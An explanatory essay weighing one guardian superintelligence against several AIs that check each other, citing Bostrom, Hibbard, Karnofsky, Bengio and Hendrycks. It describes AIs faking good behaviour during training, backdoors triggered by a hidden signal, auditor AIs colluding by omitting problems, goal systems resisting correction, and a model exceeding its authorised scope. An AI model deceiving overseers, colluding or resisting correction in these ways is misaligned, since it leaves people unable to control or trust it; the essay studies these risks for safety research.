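# One Protective Superintelligence or Several That Check Each Other

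## What a protective AI is, and what it means to have only one

A protective AI, or guardian, is an AI system, or a set of them, that has the task and the means of preventing existential catastrophes: events that would kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. No such guardian exists. The idea comes from writing about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom's case for one as a protector depends on which technology comes first. If humanity first develops advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things, including weapons, molecule by molecule), it must survive that danger and then the danger of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could help to "reduce or eliminate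 other existential risks", leaving humanity with one major danger to survive instead of two.

That argument leaves open how many protectors there should be. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and could stop any attempt to interfere with its top goal. If a protector like that failed, there would be no backup. Several protective systems that check one another might remove this weakness, but they might also bring back the arms races and wars that a single protector could have ended.

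### What a guardian would guard against

Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A ban on physics would fail because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

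Two gaps in the present world order would make a black ball deadly. Governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group inside their borders, and states have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests conflict. The gap in policing matters because a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He guesses that winning over half of them would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance whether a given technology would take one such person or thousands to bring about ruin. Protection therefore has to mean intercepting these people, far more reliably than any police force ever has.

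Relations between states pose a different problem. A weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first would push governments themselves towards catastrophe, and a protective AI that watched only laboratories and basements would miss that danger.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, adds to the list. Its premise is that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. The possible results include pathogens that spread faster than natural ones and resist treatment, nuclear arsenals that grow along with a much larger industrial base, and "mirrored" bacteria against which the human immune system has little defence. They also include swarms of armed drones the size of insects, small enough that one for each person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. The paper also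 lists a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests, so a protective AI would have to guard against other AIs too.

Speed makes all of this harder. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, by the paper's calculation. Human committees would struggle to act that fast, which is a reason to want a machine guardian and equally a reason to worry about one that must wait for the consent of others. Even a trustworthy superintelligence wouldn't deal with every danger, because some will arrive before it does.

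In Bostrom's sketch of how interception might work day to day, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing and send suspicious footage to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a police unit or a drone. If the cost fell to about 140 US dollars per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom acknowledges that he largely leaves the downsides aside. A guardian would also take over the decisions that this sketch leaves to human officers. Narrower measures, such as checking the staff of certain laboratories or allowing only a few closely monitored firms to synthesise DNA, would cover some biological dangers. Under either approach, Bostrom notes, much depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from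 conduct that ought to be allowed.

### Having only one

The word for the extreme case is singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship. So could a superintelligent machine that people hardly noticed from day to day, because it enforced only a few background conditions such as security, and that is roughly what advocates of a single guardian have in mind. A multipolar world is the opposite arrangement: several top-level powers, none of them able to overrule the rest. (Writers dispute on which side of this line a federation of guardians would fall.)

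Engineers call a part a single point of failure if its failure alone makes the whole system fail. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means having more units than the task needs so that some can fail. A hospital with two identical diesel generators has redundancy, but one bad delivery of fuel could stop both. This is a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause brings down several units. Diversity means using units built in different ways so that they do not share faults. If the hospital replaced one generator with a bank of batteries, bad fuel would no longer cut off all its backup power.

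A singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with final authority, is different from a single point of failure, which is any one part whose failure would break the whole system. A singleton could run in fifty data centres and keep working after losing forty, but it would still depend on a single set of goals. A multipolar world could also have a single point of failure if every power's guardian ran on chips from one factory or on software with the same hidden flaw.

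A single guardian is alarming because nothing would exist outside it to correct its failures. Bostrom observes that when one state among many adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and reformers can point to its neighbours as examples. None of these correctives would work against a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. "All the eggs are in one basket," he writes, and with good enough surveillance a bad singleton might last for ever. He adds that a good singleton could reduce the hazard by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within itself. But that variety would depend on the singleton, whose failure it is meant to insure against.

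### Five guardians and a laboratory

Suppose five guardian AIs watch over the world's biological research. A laboratory starts ordering equipment and DNA sequences that could be used either to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic or to develop a vaccine. The guardians can shut the laboratory down, by force if necessary, and they have perhaps a few days before a release becomes possible. Each forms its own judgement, and whether they close the laboratory depends on what rule, if any, they have for combining those judgements.

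One possible failure is a missed threat. The laboratory is making a weapon, and the guardians leave it alone because they misread the evidence, because an attacker has disabled them, or because they are still waiting for one another when the pathogen gets out. Another is wrongful action, in which the laboratory was working on a vaccine and the guardians close it anyway. The vaccine may be lost, and if the laboratory belongs to a nuclear-armed state, its government may interpret the closure as the start of a war.

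The remaining possibility is betrayal, in which a guardian turns on the people it should protect, though not necessarily out of malice. Bostrom describes how well-meaning programmers could make a mistake in the goal system and create a machine that converts the Earth into paperclip factories, or one that brings about a false utopia in which something essential to human life is permanently lost. Or the makers could get exactly what they wanted, a superintelligence that serves only them. He argues that a system with a friendly top goal can be relied on to keep it, because giving up the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. By the same reasoning, a system with a bad goal would resist correction.

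Betrayal is harder to detect by testing than the other two failures. A guardian that misreads evidence will also do so in exercises, where its operators can count the errors. But one with the wrong goals may behave perfectly until it no longer needs to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes systems that could fake good behaviour during training and afterwards in order to gain power later. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of how a guardian will behave, especially when the stakes are highest.

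A remedy for one failure can make another worse. Suppose, generously, that each of the five guardians judges correctly nine times in ten and that their errors are independent. If any one of them can order a closure, a real weapons laboratory escapes only when all five misjudge it, which happens once in 100,000 cases. But a single false alarm is enough to close a harmless laboratory, and that happens 41 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, they almost never close a harmless laboratory, but they miss 41 per cent of the real threats. If three of the five must agree, both error rates are just under 1 per cent. All these figures depend on the errors being independent, which is a large assumption. A single traitor can also exploit either extreme, by closing whatever it likes when any one guardian may act, or by withholding its consent to shelter a laboratory when all must agree.

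Other safeguards also reduce one risk while raising another. A switch that lets humans turn a guardian off gives some protection against betrayal and wrongful action, but it is also the first thing a bioterrorist or a hostile AI would try to reach. Making the guardian hard to disable keeps out both attackers and its rightful overseers. Wider surveillance catches more threats, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the technology that finds bioterrorists can also help an authoritarian government find dissenters.

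### Four designs

The simplest design is a single system that sees all the evidence and reaches one judgement about the laboratory. It acts on that judgement quickly and without debate, but nothing corrects it if the judgement is wrong.

Running one system as many copies adds redundancy but hardly any diversity. Bostrom notes that once the hardware is there, another copy of an artificial mind costs next to nothing, although efficiency might favour putting all the computing power into a single intellect. Five copies in five countries would survive a fire, a severed cable or an attack on one data centre, but they would be much less use against an error of judgement. Copies that share the same training and look at the same order forms will tend to agree about the laboratory, so five votes may carry little more information than one. If the original has the wrong goals, every copy has them too.

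Several different systems under common rules are meant to provide the diversity. Separate teams build the five guardians, using different data and, if possible, different hardware, and all five accept the same procedure. It sets what counts as evidence against a laboratory, how many guardians must agree before the laboratory is closed, who closes it, and what the other guardians do if one breaks the rules. Most proposals for guardians that check one another are of this type. Much of their difficulty lies in dealing with a guardian that breaks the rules, because a rule against it works only to the extent that the others are able and willing to enforce it.

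The last design is several independent systems with no common rules. Each belongs to a different state or company and follows its own instructions. One guardian may decide to close the laboratory while another, whose owner funds the work there, decides to defend it. The systems are diverse, and no single error or traitor controls the outcome. But the guardians can settle their disagreement only by bargaining or force, and their rivalry adds another danger.

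### Present systems and the four views

The AI systems of late 2026 have some of the abilities a guardian would need, but they are not guardians. OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 Astra model "Critical", the top of its risk scale, for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). With its cyber safeguards switched off, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test of breaking into a simulated company network, which had no human defenders, as reported in UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. It is less clear that such systems are reliable. OpenAI had held back the preceding version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization",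 according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Writers hold four main views about what should or would come of such abilities. Advocates of a single guardian believe that only one agency above all others can end arms races and ensure that nobody releases the pathogen. Advocates of mutual checking want several defensive AIs, so that if one makes a mistake or turns hostile, the others can stop it. Advocates of polycentric protection prefer many independent centres of defence that follow shared general rules, with no guardian or council of guardians at the top. Sceptics answer that several superintelligences would benefit from making a deal and acting as one, which would leave humanity with a single guardian after all.

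## The case for a single guardian

Advocates of a single guardian argue that independent powers can harm one another even when each behaves sensibly. Two governments may both prefer a world without a certain weapon and still both build it, because neither can be sure that the other will hold back. Bostrom calls situations like this coordination problems and thinks that some of them may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share power at the highest level. A single guardian could solve them by making one rule and enforcing it on everybody, even if it were no wiser than several guardians would be.

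### What a singleton could settle

Arms races are the clearest example, and they are expensive even when no war follows. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet the world's arsenals grew to 70,000 warheads by 1986. Bostrom puts the total cost of the arms race at well over 10 trillion US dollars and notes that decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Scholars disagree about how likely nuclear war was. Lundgren's 2013 estimate, which Bostrom cites, puts the superpowers' chance of avoiding it below 50%, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very low.

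If Waltz and Mueller are right, rival powers can live with terrible weapons for a long time. Bostrom responds by imagining that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed. Fear of being struck first could then have been enough to start a war. A global authority could order all the arsenals dismantled and send inspectors, or keep some weapons of its own in case a state tried to rearm.

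The other problems on Bostrom's list are further in the future. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, colonists race one another into space and burn up its resources on the way, because anyone who stops to conserve them falls behind. Bostrom used this race in a 1998 mailing-list message to explain what he meant by a singleton. The idea was more about avoiding waste on a global scale than about putting one mind in charge, and a singleton could contain many independent minds.

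Evolution might also go badly. If digital minds could copy themselves, those that only worked and made copies might crowd out those that spent time on friendship or music. Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolution to lead in desirable directions, and he suggests that a singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

He also worries that one state, group or individual might gain superintelligence first and use it to harm everyone else or seize their resources. This is an awkward reason to want a singleton because, as he says, the winner might become one. He argues that a singleton established beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. That supports agreeing on a guardian early, but it gives no reason to trust one that the winner of a race builds for itself.

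These problems call for very different amounts of power. A guardian that could find and destroy forbidden weapons might end an arms race, but steering evolution would mean deciding who or what may multiply, perhaps for ever. The more problems people expect a singleton to solve, the more damage it could do if it went wrong. Bostrom also counts the costs of getting there. An attempt to impose a singleton by force, while others still have the means to resist, could bring on the very war it was supposed to prevent. (He adds that trying to stop one from forming can be dangerous too.)

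### Protection without gaps

The vulnerable world hypothesis makes the argument more urgent. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with gaps in policing and international cooperation, and a wide range of human motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half for over a decade.

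Bostrom compares two projects that five semi-skilled people could each complete in a year. The first produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. The second produces a biological agent that can kill billions after one release, and he thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years. Police would have done well if they stopped nearly all the bomb-makers, but stopping nearly all the people making the biological agent would not be enough.

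A single uncooperative state could therefore endanger everyone. Bostrom compares even a well-governed state that refuses to monitor its laboratories because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. If each of about 195 states had a 99 per cent chance of stopping every such attempt on its territory over some period, and their failures were independent, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 14 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would be 82 per cent.

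This counts heavily against dividing the world into territories with one guardian each. It counts much less against having several guardians that all watch the whole world, because one may notice a laboratory that another missed. But overlapping protection requires every state to admit guardians it does not control, and somebody must be able to compel the states that refuse.

States might also agree too late. Governments have to explain why a measure is needed, answer objections, negotiate terms and build institutions, and one reluctant country can delay agreement for years. Meanwhile, someone could publish a simple method of mass destruction that left only hours or days to respond. Bostrom concludes that the institutions would have to exist in advance. Better policing inside each country would not be enough alone, and it might make wars worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states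 have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda very effectively.

Bostrom claims less than an advocate of a single guardian needs. His paper leaves open whether stronger global governance would be good on balance, and he doesn't say that the authority must be an AI. Powerful international institutions or one dominant superpower might do. The authority's reach could also be limited to the few conflicts and technologies that threaten devastation, leaving states to disagree about everything else. The argument therefore supports final authority only over a short list of dangers.

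### Hibbard's dilemma

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard calls the choice between one superintelligent system and many "a real dilemma". Several systems would probably serve different owners, value outcomes differently and have different models of the world, each perhaps most detailed for the part its owner controlled. They would compete, and the result could be very bad for at least some people. They might instead work out that cooperation protected their owners better, share their models and negotiate a common goal. Hibbard argues that nobody could predict which would happen, so nobody could be confident that the systems would help humanity.

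A single system would remove that uncertainty, but it would have absolute power, and its controllers would be tempted to abuse it. Hibbard's mathematics shows how small the necessary change might be. His AI chooses actions by means of a utility function, a formula that gives each possible outcome a score. In the version meant to serve everyone, the score is

(1/N) × Σ f(u_d)

where N is the number of people, u_d is the value that person d places on the outcome, and f gives extra weight to improvements for the least satisfied. A privately owned AI could use

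Σ c_d × u_d

where the weights c_d add up to 1 and might depend on how many shares each person owned. If one person's weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0, the AI serves that person alone. Most of the machine could stay as it was. Hibbard thinks a small group using AI to gain power over everyone else is a likelier threat than AI turning on humanity, and his main safeguard is transparency about how developers build and test these systems.

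He leans reluctantly towards a shared system. He describes his design as collectivist and intrusive, which goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts, but he fears that private AIs would compete dangerously and that safety rules would be hard to enforce on all of them. He does not assume a single system is achievable. If companies and countries cannot agree on one, each may build its own, and those barely able to may cut corners on ethics.

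People might learn to predict several systems better by studying how weaker versions interact, whereas practice with weaker versions would do little to reduce the power of a single system. But weak systems may be a poor guide to how superintelligent ones behave, and mistakes made while learning could be fatal. Advocates of a single guardian add that each extra system is another chance of building a bad one.

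### How one system could protect itself from within

A single guardian needs some defence against its own faults. The most detailed account of how that might work is *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible for an institution to pursue the same goal for millions of years. One example is a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The paper does not claim that such an outcome is likely.

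The institution would begin by storing its goal as one or more digital minds, which could judge cases that the writers of a set of rules never imagined. Hardware would sometimes corrupt the data, so the institution would keep several copies and accept whatever most of them agreed on. Suppose a given piece of data has a one in 1,000 chance of corruption in each copy, and that the errors are independent. A majority will be corrupt about three times in a million with three copies, and about once in 100 million with five.

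More efficient codes can achieve similar reliability with less storage. Computation also needs protection, because an early error can spread through all the later steps. The institution could break each calculation into parts, run every part on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. The total work for a calculation of w operations would then grow in proportion to w × log w, which remains manageable even when w is enormous.

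The institution would also spread its copies around the world, so that if one data centre were destroyed, the others could replace what it had held. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then erase the goal.

A machine can store its program perfectly, run it correctly and still end up with different values, because it has to learn. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that human values seem to be mixed up with habits and patterns of thought, which all change with experience, and that an AI's might be too. A copy that had spent months investigating a suspicious laboratory might start to suspect weapons where there were none. They propose starting fresh copies of the original, giving them the evidence in different orders and having them compare their conclusions. If the order changed the verdict, something other than the facts was influencing it. The institution could also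 frequently reset its working systems to a tested state and have copies less exposed to such experiences supervise the others.

They think it more likely than not that these methods could practically eliminate unwanted change from within, although they are less certain of this than of the arguments about storage. As a last resort, the institution could avoid troublesome ideas, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. That would seriously weaken a guardian, which has to understand new weapons in order to stop them. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) presents a more pessimistic view of systems at or above human level. It argues that a system with fixed and adaptable parts will often find ways to work around the fixed ones, and its view of AIs that watch over each other is equally pessimistic. It presents this as a strong feeling backed by general reasons, without a proof.

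A guardian without rivals would also have time to check that its AIs are safe. AI developers in a race may have to choose between a safe system and a faster one, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a dominant institution could forbid unsafe competitors. Its own AIs would not have to keep pace with anyone else's, so it could use slow and expensive methods to inspect them.

### A wrong goal in every copy

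All these safeguards preserve the original, including any wrong goal it started with. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the guardian starts with a ruinous goal, no number of copies will bring the chance of disaster below 5 per cent. Fresh copies also make poor inspectors, because an inspector with the same bad goal may approve of what it finds. Independent testers could miss the problem if the AI misbehaved only after a signal they could not produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that tools for reading an AI's internal computations would expose such a plan, but they are unsure how well these would work. They are also unsure about hacking, which might cause worldwide trouble under centralised power but not in a more divided world.

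A bad guardian would be almost impossible to remove, for the same reasons that a good one would be dependable. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Other regimes have fallen when a ruler died or when soldiers refused to put down a revolt. A global guardian would face no foreign armies, would not age and could rely on loyal AIs in place of soldiers. This is why Bostrom's own warning about putting all the eggs in one basket is so forceful.

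An advocate can answer that a divided world faces a new risk of catastrophe every year. Suppose a single guardian has a 10 per cent chance of starting with a ruinous goal and is otherwise perfect, while a world of rival powers has a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The rivals' total risk passes 10 per cent after a little over a century and keeps rising. This comparison favors the guardian because it assumes the guardian makes no later mistakes and the rivals never learn to manage their risks better. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually anyway. If so, refusing to build one now may leave the choice to whoever builds one later, perhaps during a crisis.

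His more direct reply to the eggs-in-one-basket problem was that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself. How much this would help depends on what went wrong. Suppose the guardian mistakenly bans a type of vaccine research everywhere except in one region with different rules. If the region's laboratories do the research safely and save lives, a guardian whose goal is to protect people has reason to lift the ban. But if the guardian's goal is wrong, the same evidence gives it no reason to change. It could abolish the region's independence or permit only variety that posed no danger to it.

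The region could protect itself only if it held something that the guardian needed and could not take. One possible example, from Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, is a surveillance system that cannot operate without permission from several independent stakeholders. If the guardian depended on that system, the stakeholders could shut off its surveillance when the guardian went wrong. They could also do so by mistake or under pressure from an attacker, and the check would last only until the guardian found another means of surveillance.

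## The case for several defensive AIs that check each other

Advocates of mutual checking want a guardian AI to be overseen by other AIs that are about as capable as it is, come from separate teams, and are outside its control. They think these overseers would be harder for the guardian to get around than stakeholders who can only switch off its surveillance. James Madison hoped for something similar from the separation of powers, which gives each branch of government the means to resist the others.

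Copies of a guardian all inherit its goal, whereas guardians built separately can have different goals, so one laboratory's mistake need not affect them all. If five laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of building a guardian with a ruinous goal, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that bad guardians outnumber good ones is only about one in 860. But the chance that at least one is bad is 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single guardian. Whether having several is an improvement therefore depends on whether the good ones can stop a bad one.

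### Setting AIs to find each other's faults

Holden Karnofsky described an early version of the idea in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please, and others want to steal the company. The child can't tell them apart, but might get them to criticise one another, and could then check a few simple facts.

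AIs could criticise each other's plans, audit each other at random and look for signs of deception in each other's internal computations. Karnofsky uses the search for computer security flaws to illustrate how to keep the checkers honest. An AI with a hidden aim may have reason to keep quiet about a flaw until it can use it, but if its training rewards it only for reporting flaws, it loses reward by keeping quiet. If several such AIs compete, each must find flaws the others missed, and an AI hiding a flaw cannot be confident that the others won't report it.

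The auditors might still coordinate against people by leaving out the most important problems they find. Karnofsky suggests using very different auditors, including some weaker and less dangerous systems, so that a deceiver would have to fool a varied group. The engineer Eric Drexler also thinks designers can make collusion difficult. Even without collusion, people may be unable to follow the argument. If one guardian reports that a laboratory's DNA order conceals a weapon, and another reports that the first is lying, human overseers may be no better able than the eight-year-old to decide which to believe.

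Karnofsky cites one experiment in which an AI that had learned to criticise its own answers helped people rate those answers more accurately. That is encouraging, but the AI was not trying to deceive anyone. He also warns that methods which work on human-like AIs could fail without anyone noticing as AIs become more capable. Even a perfect audit can only reveal a problem, and someone would still have to stop a rogue AI that had already escaped.

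### Bengio's network of laboratories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has made the fullest proposal for several defensive AIs that check each other. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) supports regulation and safety research but argues that humanity also needs a "Plan B", because some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will neglect safety, and terrorists will ignore the rules. Someone may therefore release a rogue AI, meaning a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person gave it those goals. He thinks it logical to seek help against an opponent smarter than humans from AIs that are also smarter than humans.

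Laboratories in several democracies would build these defensive AIs. Computer viruses and pathogens cross borders, so many governments might need to implement the defences. Bengio also worries about what would happen if a single democracy held the most advanced AI and then stopped being a democracy. If several countries shared the work, the others would still have AI of comparable power.

Each laboratory would be an independent non-profit whose only mission is to defend humanity safely against rogue AIs. Governments would provide most of the money, but would negotiate the terms jointly so that none could use the laboratories for its own ends. The rules would forbid any attempt to gain military or economic dominance. Bengio thinks a company would be poorly suited to this work because investors would press it to expand its market and keep its best discoveries from competitors. It might also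 compromise on safety, because an AI that cannot act by itself is safer but has fewer commercial uses.

The laboratories would keep much of their research confidential. Bengio expects the designers of rogue AIs to rely on the latest published work, so defenders could stay ahead by not publishing theirs. But the laboratories would share their progress within the network, which he thinks would speed up the research while preserving a little competition. They would also share safe, useful by-products, for example in medicine, with universities and companies.

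An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool some of their money and computing power. It would work with a global body that included non-democratic countries, and some safety methods would go to every country. Bengio does not want all the laboratories under one strong authority, because that would create another single point of failure. The umbrella organisation would therefore need enough power to enforce its standards but not enough to take over the network, and he leaves open how to strike that balance.

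The network's laboratories keep their research secret from outsiders to guard against rogue AIs built elsewhere, but share it with each other in case one of them creates a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose. The other laboratories would then already know most of what went into it. The rogue would face what Bengio calls "several good AIs of at least equal capability", four of them in a network of five laboratories. If its makers had instead been far ahead of everyone else, it could have become the dominant power on the planet.

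Bengio also gives a reason to expect better judgement from a group. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that settles on one explanation of its data, and a democracy to a system that weighs every plausible explanation. By the same reasoning, if one of the guardians from five teams concluded that a suspicious laboratory was making a weapon, the others might still consider that it could be making a vaccine.

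### A coalition against the strongest

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety reached a related design by thinking about evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish AIs. An AI that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally do better and more people will copy it. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build selfish ones that may drive the altruistic ones out. So even if one AI is designed well, something still has to restrain the rest.

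Hendrycks takes his model from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys the strongest male dominates the group, whereas humans often band together against a would-be tyrant, and weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one. Boehm calls this human pattern a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks proposes that AIs, with help from people, form a similar coalition, which he calls an AI Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. The members would give up some of their power in return for protection and order. They could have different goals as long as they cooperated to stop any member from seizing control. He wants developers to create the technical means for this cooperation early, unlike the internet's designers, who did not plan for security, an omission that decades of patches have not fully fixed.

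The coalition works only as long as no member is stronger than all the others combined. Hendrycks doubts that power among AIs will be evenly spread, and notes that eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of humanity. The members would also need a way to defeat a rogue AI, which may be difficult if it has few weaknesses. A pistol lets a weak person stop a strong one, but AIs may have no equivalent.

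An AI Leviathan would be catastrophic if its members acted together against humans. Hendrycks therefore wants them to depend on people, much as many corals and the algae inside them depend on each other. But advanced AIs would need very little that people could offer, so designers would have to create the dependence artificially, for instance by building AIs that work properly only when humans are doing well. AIs might eventually evolve out of this dependence, but he thinks it could still help in the short term.

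Several AIs can also produce a bad result together even if none of them is hostile. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. Two defensive AIs with the same broad mission could similarly interfere with each other if one closed a laboratory that the other was relying on for a vaccine. Hendrycks accepts that his coalition would replace the danger of a single powerful AI with systemic dangers like these. He claims only that a group with differing goals would plausibly be less risky.

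### What has to be true

Mutual protection depends on four assumptions, and some of the ways of satisfying one of them make another less likely to hold.

The defensive AIs have to stay close in capability. Suppose five laboratories have equally strong AIs, and one makes a discovery that quadruples the strength of its AI and keeps it secret. If strengths add up, that AI now matches the other four combined. Bengio's rules would require the laboratory to share the discovery, but the others could enforce this only if they knew about it. The gap could also open quickly. Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, observes that once an AI can do research as well as the best humans, its developer could run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated researchers in parallel.

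The case for several AIs depends on their failures being largely independent. In the example of five laboratories that each have a 5 per cent chance of building a bad guardian, the chance of a bad majority was about 0.12 per cent. A further 1 per cent chance that one shared flaw corrupts all five would raise this nearly tenfold, to about 1.1 per cent. Sharing keeps the laboratories level, but it also makes shared flaws more likely, because a mistaken safety method can spread through the network as easily as a good one. If the laboratories shared less, their failures would be more independent, but one of them could more easily pull ahead.

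A good AI may also be unable to defend against an equally capable bad one if attacking is easier than defending. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that friendly superintelligences are "no guarantee of protection" against rogue ones. In their example, an AI secretly prepares a lethal and highly contagious virus and releases it. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and production could still take months or years, during which the attacker could release more viruses.

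This is a serious problem for the plural design, and it was raised by a group whose leader also wrote the fullest proposal for that design. If one rogue guardian can cause a catastrophe alone, outnumbering it four to one gives little protection. The relevant risk is then the 23 per cent chance that at least one of the five guardians is bad, compared with 5 per cent for a single guardian. Several guardians would be safer against such attacks only if they usually caught one another during the preparations, which would require close and constant inspection of each other's laboratories and computers.

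Finally, secrets have to stay inside the network. If each of five laboratories has a 3 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 14 per cent. Because the laboratories share their work, one leak could reveal most of what all five know. Secrecy is also little use against a rogue AI that starts inside a member laboratory, since it may already know the others' defences.

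Countries outside the network would have their own reason to distrust the secrecy, since they would see democracies, some of them rivals, building extremely powerful AI and promising not to use it for dominance. Bengio wrote in his 2024 paper that there was still no reliable way to verify whether countries were keeping to an AI treaty, but suggested that controls built into AI hardware might eventually provide one. Until outsiders can check the promise, a defensive network could start the kind of arms race that Bengio wants it to prevent.

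### From defensive agents to a disinterested predictor

Bengio recommended the network again in 2024, comparing it to CERN, the physics laboratory that several countries created by international convention. He also distinguished methods of testing and restraining AI, which the world could safely share, from research that makes AI more capable, which would increase the danger if it spread. The two are hard to separate, because an AI that is better at predicting harm has to be more capable.

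Since then he has focused more on what kind of AI could safely do the checking. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for another AI by examining each proposed action and blocking any that was too likely to violate a plausible interpretation of the safety rules. It might, for example, stop a guardian from closing a laboratory in a nuclear-armed state if the closure seemed likely to start a war.

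A checker with no goals would have nothing to gain from joining a conspiracy, so adding one is a better answer to collusion than adding another guardian. But it can block only the AIs it is connected to. A terrorist who builds a rogue AI will not install the checker, so something else would still have to stop that AI. The paper also acknowledges that somebody could turn the checker, which is a predictor, into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each step.

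*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the latest work on this approach at LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. It gives a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers in the world, so it would not teach the system to manipulate people. To cause serious harm, the system would have to coordinate its dishonesty across many separate answers. How much protection this gives in practice will depend on whether developers can meet the conditions in a real system.

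His political argument has also broadened. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three dangers: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He wants societies to manage advanced AI as a global public good. That could include a network of laboratories, but it could also include treaties and regulators with no defensive AI of their own.

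### Steps towards a network

LawZero is a partial step towards the network that Bengio described in 2023. It resembles a member of that network because it is a non-profit laboratory with public money from two democracies. Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It plans to open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. But LawZero is one organisation with one main design, and its Berlin office would not be an independent team. If the Scientist AI had a hidden flaw, both countries would have funded the same flawed system.

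In October 2026 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow Turing Award winner, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Their open letter also asks that AI breaches be made public. A regulator could do part of the umbrella organisation's work, such as setting safety standards, and public reports would help developers learn from one another's failures. Both are still only requests, and neither would provide an AI able to stop a rogue one.

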